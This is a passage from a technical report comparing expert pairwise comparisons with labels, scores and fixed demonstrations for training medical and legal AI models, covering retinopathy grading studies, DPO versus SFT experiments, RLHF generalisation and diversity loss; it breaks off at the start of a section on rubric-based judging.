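Some panels disagree less over labels. *Artificial Intelligence for Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2022) reports that 34 members of the committee that revised the international classification of the disease judged 30 photographs for plus disease. Between pairs of members, the mean weighted kappa was 0.67 and the mean correlation was 0.88. These photographs were different from those the previous panel judged, so we can't tell whether the experts had come to agree more or the cases were easier. When a panel agrees this closely on labels, a developer has much less to gain from asking it to compare cases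 instead.

### Training on comparisons instead of labels

Higher agreement between experts does not necessarily produce a better model. In *Improved Training Efficiency for Retinopathy of Prematurity Deep Learning Models*, Hanif, Yıldız and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on either labels or comparisons and tested them on 5,561 other images. For the first training set, 13 experts labelled 100 images and five made more than 4,000 comparisons. For the second, the 34 committee members labelled and compared 30 images.

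Both kinds of network started from the same image-recognition model, pretrained on everyday photographs. One learned to predict an image's label, while the other learned from the comparisons to give each image a severity score, using the Bradley–Terry formula as a reward model does. The networks then had to distinguish normal eyes from abnormal ones, and to distinguish plus disease from everything else.

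With equal numbers of judgments, the networks trained on comparisons did better than those trained on labels, on both tasks and with both training sets. In the largest of these tests on the second set, the experts' 204 judgments were either labels for six images or comparisons of six pairs. Hanif and colleagues also tested the two methods with equal numbers of images. This gives comparisons an advantage, because 24 images have 24 labels per expert but 276 possible pairs. Even so, comparisons were significantly better only on the second set, where the team could test just three and six images. On the first set, with 8, 16 and 24 images, there was no significant difference.

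The advantage of comparisons also shrank as the training sets grew. Three runs at each size are too few to show at what size it disappears. The experiment supports using comparisons when a developer has a few dozen cases and little of the experts' time, but it provides little evidence about what works with thousands of labelled cases.

Hanif and colleagues measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC depends only on how the network orders the images. The team also classified every eye with a severity score above 0.5 as diseased, but that cut-off doesn't affect the AUC. The experiment therefore shows that networks learn to order images efficiently from comparisons, but not whether using them for diagnosis would lead to the right infants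 being treated.

Comparisons also take more work if experts judge every pair. An expert gives 100 labels for 100 images, but the same images form 4,950 pairs. A developer can have experts compare only some of the pairs, and researchers have since tried to find out how few are enough.

### Putting the cut-off back

A hospital still needs a decision about each infant, so someone has to turn a severity score into a diagnosis. One approach is to give the clinician the score. In *Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Generated Vascular Severity Score Improved Plus Disease Diagnosis* (2024), Coyner, Young and colleagues had eleven specialists make diagnoses from 150 eye examinations of 110 infants and estimate each eye's severity from 1 to 9. A month later, the specialists repeated the task with an AI system's severity score beside the images. Their agreement with a reference diagnosis rose from a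 mean kappa of 0.69 to 0.81, and their AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

A shared score can bring doctors' different cut-points closer together, which probably explains part of the result. But every specialist did the unaided round first, and no group repeated the task without the score, so the study cannot separate the effect of the score from that of practice. A shared score would also make doctors agree more even if it were wrong. Coyner's team guarded against this by measuring agreement with a reference diagnosis, although that reference rests on three experts' labels and a bedside examination. The study also tested the use of a severity scale, not the value of comparisons, and a continuous score need not come from pairwise judgments. Taylor, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Monitoring Disease Progression with a Quantitative Severity Scale for Retinopathy of Prematurity*, derived one from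 an algorithm designed to evaluate plus disease.

The alternative is to let the training method place the cut-offs. Sahu, Hayashi and Nagahara (2026), in *DOSE*, describe a way to learn grades from a fraction of the possible comparisons. It works in three steps:

1. Link all the comparisons into one network of images, and rank the images by a random walk that tends to move from milder images to more severe ones. If A beat B and B beat C, this places A above C although nobody compared them.
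2. Train an image model to give severity scores that fit the comparisons, and push images further apart if their ranks differ more.
3. Cut the line of scores into a set number of grades, so that scores within a grade lie close together and images marked as equally severe stay in the same grade.

The team tested the method on photographs of acne, retinal images of diabetic eye disease and colonoscopy images of ulcerative colitis. With comparisons for half of all pairs, it assigned the right grade to 74.8% of the acne photographs, 84.0% of the retinal images and 78.0% of the colonoscopy images. A classifier trained on every grade scored 78.6%, 86.6% and 78.0%. With comparisons for only 5% of pairs, the method's accuracy on the colonoscopy images fell to 56.4%.

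Sahu and colleagues computed these comparisons from existing grades instead of asking doctors to make them, and they acknowledge that their data therefore contain no real disagreement between annotators. This also affects the third step. Their program marks two images as equal exactly when they have the same grade, so the ties carry information about where the original graders drew the lines between grades. A doctor who calls two eyes equal may only mean that they look much the same, and two such eyes can still have different grades. The comparisons are also "sparse" only relative to the number of possible pairs. A thousand images form 499,500 pairs, so comparing 5% of them takes nearly 25,000 judgments, while labelling each image takes a thousand.

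### When comparisons beat scores

A developer can also ask for a number, such as severity from 0 to 100, instead of a yes or no. A number looks more informative than a comparison, because you can turn two numbers into a comparison but can't recover the numbers from it. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. In each of seven experiments, they randomly assigned 100 people to give either scores or comparisons. To make the results comparable, they turned each scorer's consecutive answers into comparisons.

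| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
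| Identifying piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing had a lower error than labelling in all seven tasks, though only slightly for taglines, the task most like professional writing. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so for those two tasks "error" means how often people's answers disagreed. The times are medians for the whole task, and comparing may have saved time partly because people gave fewer answers, since one comparison covers two items.

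Shah and colleagues compared each scorer's answers only with that same person's other answers, so differences in cut-points, which make some people score higher than others, cannot explain this result. People seem to judge two things side by side more accurately than each one alone. The scorers were amateurs doing short tasks, however, and a specialist who has graded eyes for twenty years may give steadier scores.

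A comparison still records only which item won, so lower noise does not settle the choice. For their mathematical result, Shah and colleagues assume $n$ judgments spread evenly over $d$ cases. A score equals the true severity plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison depends on the difference in severity plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$. The average squared error per case, for the best possible estimate in the worst case, is then

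$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,h\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{h^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

The number $h$ is at most 0.25 and gets smaller as the cases spread further apart relative to the noise. Both errors grow with $d$ and shrink with $n$ in the same way. For a given spread of cases, the choice between comparing and labelling therefore depends on the ratio of $\sigma_o$ to $\sigma_c$, and is the same for a hundred cases as for ten thousand. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) extends this to a wider family of models that includes Bradley–Terry.

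The limits are too loose to use as a rule. Even in the most favourable case, they guarantee a lower error from comparisons only when scores are about nine times as noisy as comparisons, and a lower error from scores only when comparisons are more than seventy times as noisy as scores. A standard large-sample approximation is more useful. For cases that lie close together, it gives an error with comparisons of about $(\pi/4)\,d\,\sigma_o^2/n$, so comparisons are more accurate if their noise, $\sigma_o$, is less than about 1.13 times the noise in scores, $\sigma_c$.

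In the threshold model, a doctor's noise is 1 at each look. If doctors compare two cases by looking at each separately, the noise in the comparison, $\sigma_o$, is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. If all doctors are equally strict, the noise in a score, $\sigma_c$, is 1, and the error with comparisons is 57% higher than with scores. But if a different doctor scores each case, differences in strictness add to the noise in scores. Comparisons have the lower error once the standard deviation of strictness exceeds about 0.76. Cut-points of 4 and 6 have a standard deviation of 1, so comparisons work better for those doctors.

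If every doctor scores the same large set of cases, an analyst can also remove most of the differences in strictness by subtracting each doctor's average score. Comparing two cases then works better only if seeing them side by side makes judgments less noisy, as it seems to have done on Mechanical Turk.

Shah and colleagues (2014) advise estimating both kinds of noise in a small trial on cases with known answers. Where no answers exist, a developer can use the method they applied to taglines. Several professionals score and compare the same thirty cases, and the developer converts each person's scores into comparisons and checks whether these or the direct comparisons produce less disagreement between people. The pairs should vary in how far apart the two cases are in severity. Under Thurstone's model, a near-tie gives about five times as much information about the difference in severity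 as a pair two noise units apart, where almost everyone gives the same answer. The cases at 5 and 5.2 are therefore worth keeping despite the 51% agreement, although it takes many votes to put them in order.

### What a ranking leaves out

A doctor could not tell from a perfect ranking of Fleck's 42 examinations whether to treat the top 14 or the top 8. Only differences in severity affect a comparison, so, as Shah and colleagues note in the 2015 paper, pairwise data cannot recover the absolute level. Choosing a cut-off requires evidence about what happens to infants on either side of it, and Fleck and colleagues give some. At two years, 23 of 718 children in the UK trial had severe visual impairment (3.2%), compared with 5 of 911 in Australia (0.55%) and 1 of 340 in New Zealand (0.29%). They conclude that treating fewer infants did not lead to more cases of severe visual impairment. That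 counts against the idea that the Australian and New Zealand doctors were missing cases, but it doesn't show that the British doctors treated too many. The infants were not randomly assigned to countries. Also, among the 18 affected British children for whom the team had details, 12 had damage to the visual parts of the brain and only four had a detached retina.

Doctors can rank thirty healthy eyes just as they can rank thirty diseased ones, so the eye ranked worst may need no treatment. If a hospital in Leeds compares only its own images and one in Sydney does the same, the developer cannot merge the two rankings without some comparisons between Leeds and Sydney images. To set a cut-off, the developer can add an anchor, such as an agreed photograph of borderline plus disease, and ask doctors whether each new eye looks worse. Every doctor then uses the same cut-off, though somebody still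 has to choose the photograph and justify it. If the profession later moves its cut-off, the old rankings remain usable and only the anchor has to change.

All of this assumes that the judges are assessing the same kind of severity. In framework disagreement they are not, and comparisons can then produce less agreement than labels. Suppose two solicitors are judging two letters of advice to the client with the £80,000 offer. Letter A rates 5 for the money it would probably bring her and 3 for certainty, and letter B rates the reverse. One solicitor judges only by money and the other only by certainty, each with noise of 1. Each picks her own favourite 92% of the time, so they agree on the better letter only about 14% of the time. If they had instead labelled each letter as adequate or not, with a cut-point of 2, they would have agreed about 84% of the time, because both letters are acceptable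 to both solicitors, who differ only on which is better.

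## Whether preference training generalises better than training on fixed answers

Generalisation is how well a trained model does on cases that differ from those in its training, such as drafting a liability clause for a lease after learning from software contracts. A common view is that preference training generalises better than SFT on fixed answers. Results from the retinal networks that Hanif and colleagues trained cannot settle whether this is true of language models, because those networks only scored images and did not generate text.

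Four arguments support the common view that preference training generalises better. Judging an answer may be easier than producing one. RLHF trains a model on its own answers, so it can correct the errors that model makes. Rejected answers contain information that SFT never uses. Training on a single fixed answer penalises every other acceptable answer.

The arguments apply to some methods more than others. In RLHF, the model writes new answers throughout training, while DPO in its usual form uses a fixed set of answer pairs that people or other models may have written. The main comparisons with SFT in medicine and law used DPO, so they cannot test whether a model gains from training on its own answers.

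### When judging is easier than producing

RLHF trains a reward model on human comparisons, then uses it to train the language model by reinforcement learning. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this two-stage method has produced the strongest results, even though a developer who fits the language model directly to the comparisons, as DPO does, starts with at least as much information. The reward model can only lose information from the comparisons, and the answers that the language model writes during reinforcement learning add none, because no person judges them.

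Swamy's team examined several explanations in theory and in experiments, and found most support for a gap between generating and verifying. On some tasks, a simple rule is enough to recognise a good answer, while the rule for writing one is complicated. Suppose lawyers' choices between liability clauses depend on three yes-or-no features: whether the clause caps total liability, whether it leaves fraud outside the cap, and whether it defines "loss". A few hundred comparisons could show which of the eight combinations lawyers prefer, but the number of possible 200-word clauses is astronomically large. The reward model adds no facts about what lawyers want, but it can learn the simple rule first. Reinforcement learning then searches only among ways of writing that score well under that rule, which makes the search much smaller.

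This explanation compares RLHF with direct training on the same preferences. It probably extends to SFT, since a model that copies demonstrations also has to learn the complicated rule for writing answers, though this is an additional inference.

Preference training should have less of an advantage when judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing one. A second solicitor judging whether the client should refuse an £80,000 settlement must estimate the client's chance of winning and the likely award, which is most of the work of advising her. A reward model for such advice would have to learn almost everything the adviser knows.

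For *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 pairs of answers to tasks in Chinese law and asked many language models and reward models to pick the better answer in each pair. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was right on 91.8% of the pairs about legal knowledge and 82.7% of those about drafting documents. LegalOne-8B, a model trained for law, scored 74.7% overall, slightly less than the 75.7% of Qwen3-8B, a general model of about the same size. Huang and colleagues suggest that solving legal tasks and judging legal answers may be separate skills.

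They also had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write four answers to each of 100 questions from two other legal benchmarks, and had a judge choose one. Without selection, the small model's average score was 51.0. It rose to 54.3 when Claude Opus 4.5 chose and to 51.9 when Qwen3-8B chose, but fell slightly, to 50.9, with one reward model as the judge. A fair test of whether judging is easier than writing needs a judge about as capable as the writer. Qwen3-8B is still twice the writer's size, and it raised the score by less than a point. These differences are small and come from only 100 questions, but they suggest that developers cannot assume judging legal answers is easier than writing them.

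### Training on the model's own answers

SFT trains a model to continue a lawyer's words, but when the model is used, it has to continue its own. If it makes a mistake in 1% of sentences, about 18% of its twenty-sentence drafts contain at least one, and after the first mistake the model is writing in a situation that no demonstration covers. RLHF scores whole drafts written by the model being trained, so it can make that model's typical mistakes less likely.

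Preference training can generalise better than training on fixed answers only if the reward model penalises the model's mistakes. Suppose the model tends to cap liability in one clause of a contract and accidentally remove the cap three clauses later. If no judge saw such a draft, or judges overlooked the problem, the reward model may score it highly, and more practice will not help. This follows from Swamy and colleagues' point that sampling creates no new information about what people want.

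The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning generalises better is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu and colleagues (2025). One of their tasks is a card game in which the model must combine four numbers into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did well under the old rule but often failed under the new one, while models that had reinforcement learning after SFT handled the new rule better. However, a program checked every formula, so the result is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The study didn't test rewards based on human preferences, such as those of lawyers who disagree.

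Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the experiment and traced much of the failure to the training data. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training data always called the moves up, down, left and right. A Qwen model trained on answers alone solved 98% of puzzles that used those names. When the instructions renamed the moves, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4, it solved none.

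The team then gave the model the new instructions but still accepted the old words as moves, and it solved 93% of the puzzles. It had learned the puzzle but also learned to ignore the instructions, because they had never varied in training. When the team replaced the four names with random words in each training example, success on the renamed puzzles rose to between 84% and 92%.

Varied instructions did not help with harder puzzles, and the Qwen model's success rate fell from 19% to 9% on a larger grid with two boxes. Demonstrations that showed the reasoning steps as well as the answer helped with these puzzles.

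| Training of the Qwen model | Familiar puzzles | Renamed moves | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT, varied instructions | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
| SFT, varied instructions and reasoning | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90% | 55–76% | 10% |

Results on the card game were similar, except that a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning solved 37% of games that used five cards instead of four, compared with 23% for one trained by SFT with varied instructions and reasoning.

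These results are weaker evidence for SFT than they appear. The reinforcement learning may have gone badly, since the Llama model solved only 43% of even the familiar Sokoban puzzles afterwards. More importantly, the worked reasoning came from a model that the team had already trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. They sampled sixteen solutions per question and kept the correct ones, so the SFT models learned from solutions produced through reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that good demonstrations can pass on most of reinforcement learning's advantage, but not that a developer can do without reinforcement learning. Developers also cannot filter a solicitor's advice for correct answers in this way. Lin and colleagues say that their results may not hold for open-ended writing.

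They also tested whether reinforcement learning generalises better because it keeps models closer to their starting point. Earlier studies had found that models drift less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and forget less of what they knew. If that were the main reason for better generalisation, penalising drift during SFT should close the gap. The penalty did improve on SFT with bare answers, but when the moves were renamed, it helped less than varied instructions did.

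A fair comparison between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training requires varied instructions in the SFT data. Otherwise, SFT may do poorly only because every training example began with the same paragraph.

### What a rejected answer adds

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on the preferred answer and ignores the rejected one. This matters most when the two are similar. A clause that says the supplier "shall not be liable" shares nearly all its words with one that leaves out the "not", so training on the first can make the second more probable too. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both answers, training the model to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one.

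*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods in an appendix. The researchers wanted a reward model for systems that look up legal passages before answering. It should prefer answers that the passages support, and prefer a refusal if the passages do not contain the answer. They trained Ministral-8B twice on the same 2,540 pairs of answers, once by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred answers and once by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on both answers in each pair. They then measured how often each version gave the preferred answer in an unseen pair the higher probability.

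| Test pairs | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (373) | 56.8% | 60.3% | 72.7% |
| Legal (156) | 56.4% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

The difference is very large, but the test favours DPO because it checks which of two answers is more probable, and DPO training widens the gap between the two probabilities. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge this and believe it explains the result. They did not test whether the DPO-trained model writes better legal answers. The experiment is good evidence that rejected answers help a model tell good answers from bad ones, which is all a reward model needs to do, but weak evidence that they help a model draft better answers.

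Their legal pairs also contain little that lawyers would argue about. The team started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, each with a reference answer. Four language models answered the questions, and another model labelled the answers. Of the 1,220 resulting pairs, 957 depend only on whether a model should have answered or refused. Another 169 depend on whether the passages support the answer, 56 on whether it is correct and 38 on whether it is complete.

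The way a team builds its preference pairs turned out to matter more than the number of pairs. In one set of legal pairs, refusals were about 11 tokens long and answers about 100. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities, so longer responses get lower totals. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, an 11-token refusal totals -7.6 and a 100-token answer totals -69. The model can then learn from the difference in length instead of the legal content.

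Franzone's team had Ministral-8B rewrite the short answers so that both sides of a pair had similar lengths. On their legal benchmark, which they also scored by average probability per token to reduce the effect of length, the results for Ministral-8B were:

| Training pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Legal, original lengths | 61.9% |
| General | 67.6% |
| Legal, balanced lengths | 81.8% |
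| General and legal, balanced lengths | 84.9% |

General pairs about using sources contained no law, but they helped more than the original legal pairs. The jump after balancing is harder to interpret because the rewriting changed more than length. Where the passages contained the answer, the rejected response had usually been a needless refusal, and the team replaced it with a confident answer that ignored the passages. These pairs now teach a model not to make things up, rather than to answer when it can. The team also rewrote the test pairs in the same way, so a model may have learned to recognise the rewriting.

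Huang and colleagues' benchmark is also called LegalRewardBench but is a separate project. Its pairs also start from reference answers. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each task, a language model scored answers against the rubric, and the team paired answers whose scores clearly differed. An annotator then checked every pair, and the team kept only those where the annotator agreed with the automatic scores. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the cases where legal judgement differed from the rubric scores.

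In one study, training on pairs of legal answers did not help much. The researchers built 39,000 training pairs, using GPT-5.2 to score answers against reference answers, and trained Qwen3-8B as a judge in two ways. The untrained model picked the right answer 75.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 73.0% in a version trained with the Bradley–Terry formula to output a score, and rose to 79.0% in a version that writes out its verdict. The untrained model did better than both, at 82.3%, when it was shown the reference answer. An older model, Qwen2.5-7B, gained more from training, rising from 65.8% to 72.6% with the scoring version. Training on tens of thousands of comparisons therefore does not necessarily produce a better judge, and where a reference answer exists, showing it to the judge may be more useful than training on pairs made from it.

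### Four clinical tasks

The most direct comparison in a professional field comes from Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. They tested two small models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), on four kinds of task, one of which had two parts. They trained each model with SFT, then trained the best SFT version further with DPO, so the results compare SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO stage took two to four times as much compute as the SFT stage.

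| Task | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Llama, SFT → DPO | Mistral, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a urinary infection by a rule | Physician's diagnosis | The other diagnosis | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Exam questions on diagnosis and treatment | Answer key | Random wrong option | 28% → 36% | 33% → 40% |
| Summarising hospital notes (scale 1 to 5) | GPT-4's summary | Llama 2's summary | 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.98 → 4.08 |
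| Choosing who replies to a patient's message | One physician's choice | The other choice | 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.52 → 0.66 |
| Deciding whether a message is urgent | One physician's choice | The other choice | 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.87 → 0.85 |

(The figures for the first task and the last two are F1 scores, which combine how many true cases a model finds with how many of its alarms are right. For Mistral's choice of who replies after SFT, the paper's summary gives 0.52 and its main text 0.58.)

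Direct preference optimisation (DPO) brought no gain on the infection task, where the rule was explicit and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had already almost solved it. On exam questions, DPO brought statistically significant gains for both Llama and Mistral. On urgency, Llama improved a good deal but Mistral did not.

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT teaches simple word associations, while DPO allows deeper comprehension because it contrasts good and bad examples. No experiment in the paper tests this, and the explanation may differ between tasks because the pairs came from different sources. On the exam questions, the rejected answers were wrong options written by the examiners, so they gave the model in DPO training information about plausible mistakes that the model in SFT never saw.

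Urgency has only two possible answers, so if the physician chose "urgent", recording that "not urgent" was rejected adds no information. SFT already lowers the probability of one answer whenever it raises that of the other. The same is true of who should reply. The large gains on those tasks must come from something else, perhaps the different shape of the DPO loss or the extra round of training. A second round of SFT with the same amount of compute would have helped to show which of these explained the gains. The team did train until the error on held-out data levelled off, so more SFT might have achieved little, but they did not report trying it.

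The summaries have a different problem, which is that GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the results. A model that learned to write more like GPT-4 would score higher even if doctors didn't find its summaries more useful.

The tasks also involve little disagreement. One physician sorted 2,400 patient messages, and the team left out those that were ambiguous or needed no reply, leaving 1,800. The physicians who graded the exam answers agreed 97.2% of the time. The study shows that the method behind preference training can beat SFT where an answer key exists, but not whether it still does when two physicians would send the same message to different people.

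### Three good answers, one in the data

The argument about acceptable alternatives is the most specific to tasks without a single correct answer. Suppose a model can write four liability clauses. It writes A, B and C, which are equally good, 30% of the time each, and D, which is bad, 10% of the time. The training data contain only A.

The SFT loss is $-\log p_A$, which is lowest when the model writes A every time. B and C count as errors exactly as D does. In the early stages of training they even fare worse. Let each clause have its own adjustable score $z$, from which the model computes the probabilities by the same exponential formula as Bradley–Terry, with all four clauses in the denominator. One training step of size 1 then changes the scores by

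$$z_A \to z_A + (1 - p_A), \qquad z_k \to z_k - p_k \quad \text{for } k = B, C, D$$

The step lowers each of the other clauses in proportion to how probable it was. B and C were more probable than D, so the step lowers them more.

| Clause | At the start | After one step of SFT on A | Ideal model trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 30% | 53.0% | 33.1% |
| B (good) | 30% | 19.5% | 33.1% |
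| C (good) | 30% | 19.5% | 33.1% |
| D (bad) | 10% | 7.9% | 0.6% |

In one step, B loses 35% of its probability and D loses 21%. In a real model the clauses share parameters, so learning A may also raise the probability of a similar clause, and the losses may be smaller.

The last column assumes that lawyers compared all four clauses, split evenly between A, B and C, and that 19 in 20 preferred each of these to D. The three good clauses then have equal rewards, and D's reward is lower by log 19, or 2.94. With $\beta$ at 1, the formula for the ideal model gives the percentages shown, so the model still produces all three good clauses and almost never produces D.

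The advantage comes from the data at least as much as from the method. SFT would also have kept all three good clauses if the demonstrations had included them equally often. Preference pairs can also penalise good alternatives, as a fixed answer does. If a developer treats A as the reference and labels B the loser because it came from a weaker model, preference training directly makes B less likely, even if B is just as good. Something like this may have happened with Savage and colleagues' summaries, where Llama 2's version was always the loser, whether or not it was just as good.

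Huang and colleagues' results fit the idea that a single reference answer represents some tasks better than others. They tested seven models as judges, with and without the reference answer. All seven judged legal knowledge more accurately with it, but for drafting, three improved and four got slightly worse. The drafting test has 124 pairs, so a change of five points is only about six pairs, and the individual changes prove little. Still, a court document can be good without resembling the reference, and a model that compares the two may mark the document down for being different.

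### Loss of diversity after RLHF

RLHF has tended to make a model's answers less varied, although the example with four clauses suggests that preference training should keep them varied. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), found that RLHF did better than SFT on new kinds of input but produced less varied answers. The models are old by now, but the study compares the two methods directly. Chaudhari and colleagues likewise describe RLHF models as generalising well to new prompts while concentrating their probability on a few likely answers.

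One probable reason is that a reward model never gives equally good answers exactly equal scores. Suppose it gives clauses A, B and C scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. A difference of 0.1 corresponds to a vote of about 52 to 48, which could easily be chance. With $\beta$ at 1, the ideal model writes A 37% of the time, B 33% and C 30%. With $\beta$ at 0.05, it writes A 87% of the time, B 12% and C less than 2%, so training has almost eliminated C even though the judges expressed no real preference between the three.

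How much this matters depends on the use. A law firm that wants one sound clause loses little if the model always writes A. A solicitor who asks for several ways to respond to the £80,000 offer may get the same advice three times in different words. The model may also be overconfident. Chaudhari and colleagues note that before RLHF, the probabilities models assign often match how frequently they are right, and that RLHF can destroy this match. Evaluations can also miss the loss of variety, because a model that can produce only one good approach looks as capable as one that can produce three if the test scores a single answer per question.

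A developer can measure the loss of variety by generating, say, twenty answers to each of fifty tasks before and after training, and having a professional group the answers by approach. Counting different words would not be enough, because two contract clauses can share most of their words but allocate risk in opposite ways.

### From Victorian criminal law to American housing law

Franzone and colleagues tested whether what their models had learned would carry over to another legal system. They gave models trained by DPO on the general pairs and the Victorian pairs two sets of questions from the United States. The first set has 500 yes-or-no questions about state housing law, each with the relevant statute. The second has 117 questions from the bar exam, each with a passage of case law.

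| Model | Housing law, before → after | Bar exam, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 54.2% → 70.4% | 56.4% → 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.8% → 55.4% | 54.7% → 54.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.8% → 53.0% | 60.7% → 61.5% |

Only Ministral's gain on housing law is clearly larger than the margin of error. Before training, Ministral answered "Yes" almost every time, so it was right on all the questions where the answer was yes and on 0.3% of those where it was no. After training, it was right on 60.7% of the yes questions and 74.2% of the no questions. Much of the gain came from no longer answering "Yes" almost every time, but not all of it, because guessing at random would have been right on only half of each group.

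The team suggests that the skill of using sources properly transfers more easily than knowledge of a particular legal system. That is plausible, because judging whether a passage supports an answer is much the same task in Australia and the United States. However, they report no results for the SFT version on the American questions, so the experiment shows some transfer after preference training but not whether it is greater than after SFT.

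### A mathematical guarantee and its assumptions

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a limit on how far a trained model can fall short of the best possible one. Let $J(\pi)$ be the value of the RLHF objective for a model $\pi$, averaged over all tasks. If $\pi^*$ is the best model and $\hat{\pi}$ is the one that training finds from $n$ tasks, then with high probability

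$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

The symbol $\tilde{O}$ omits constants and slowly growing factors. Quadrupling the number of tasks roughly halves the limit. The limit does not grow with the number of features that describe an answer, which is encouraging because language models use thousands of features.

The proof assumes that the true reward of every answer is already known, rather than learned from comparisons, and that this reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. It also assumes that everyone shares the same reward function, so the theorem doesn't apply if two solicitors value money and certainty differently.

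The central assumption is that any feature of a new case is almost entirely a combination of features that occurred in training, and that whatever is left over shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If all the training contracts fall under English law, a Scottish contract may involve a rule that no combination of them contains, and adding more English contracts will not help. The formula also averages over the same population of tasks that supplied the training data, so it covers the next software contract better than the lease.

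Li's team extends the result to models that reach their settings by repeated small steps, as in real training. To keep the same rate, the proof requires about $n^2$ steps if each step uses all $n$ tasks, and $n^4$ if each step uses one. With 1,000 tasks, that is a million or a trillion steps, though real training may need far fewer. Li and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with 24 and 32 features, but did not compare RLHF with SFT. The theorem is a reason to think that RLHF can generalise to similar cases, but it does not show whether RLHF does so better than SFT.

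### When to expect preferences to generalise better

The evidence gives a developer reason to prefer comparisons to fixed answers under certain conditions:

- Professionals can recognise a good answer with much less work than it takes to write one. This is the condition behind Swamy and colleagues' explanation, and it applies to RLHF more than to DPO.
- The rejected answers are mistakes that a model might really make, as on the medical exam questions. If the task has two categories, the rejected answer adds nothing.
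- Winners and losers do not differ systematically in length or in who wrote them.
- The data contain several of the acceptable answers, and none of these loses merely because it differs from a reference. The developer also has to set $\beta$ high enough to keep them.
- The new cases raise the same sort of question as the old ones, even if the subject changes.

SFT is the better first choice if the task follows an explicit rule or the developer can obtain varied demonstrations with sound reasoning. It is cheaper, and adding DPO did not improve results on Savage and colleagues' infection task.

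Very little of this evidence comes from professionals' own preferences on disputed questions. In the medical study, the pairs came from an answer key, from physicians who sorted cases into two categories, or from a stronger and a weaker model. In both legal projects, language models scored the training answers, using reference answers as a guide. Chu's and Lin's teams used puzzles that a program can check, and Li's team assumed the true reward was known. None of these experiments trained a model on the choices of solicitors who disagree about what good advice is, so the claim that preference training generalises better on such questions is an extrapolation from tasks where people mostly agree.

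A firm could test the claim on its own work. Its lawyers would spend equal hours writing answers and comparing them, on the same cases and with varied instructions. The firm would then train one model by SFT on the written answers and another by SFT followed by DPO, with extra SFT for the first so that both use the same amount of computing. Lawyers who supplied no training data would judge both models' answers on a type of contract that neither model had seen, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The firm should report results separately for lawyers who act for suppliers and those who act for customers, since a model that pleases 60% of the panel may have learned only what one side wants.

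## Asking professionals for comparisons or for scores against written criteria

A professional can judge a model's drafts by comparing two and picking the better one, or by scoring each against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The choice determines what the model learns from, how much expert time the developer pays for and what an auditor can check afterwards. In its legal benchmark, BigLaw Bench, the company Harvey scores drafts against rubrics, while GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks in law and other fields, uses comparisons. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *JudgmentBench* that developers rarely justify their choice. The researchers tested both methods on the same tasks with one pool of lawyers.

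### One clause, judged both ways

One of their tasks is to revise the indemnification clause in a warrant agreement so that it favours the client more. (The clause settles who pays for certain losses, and a warrant is a right to buy shares at a set price.)

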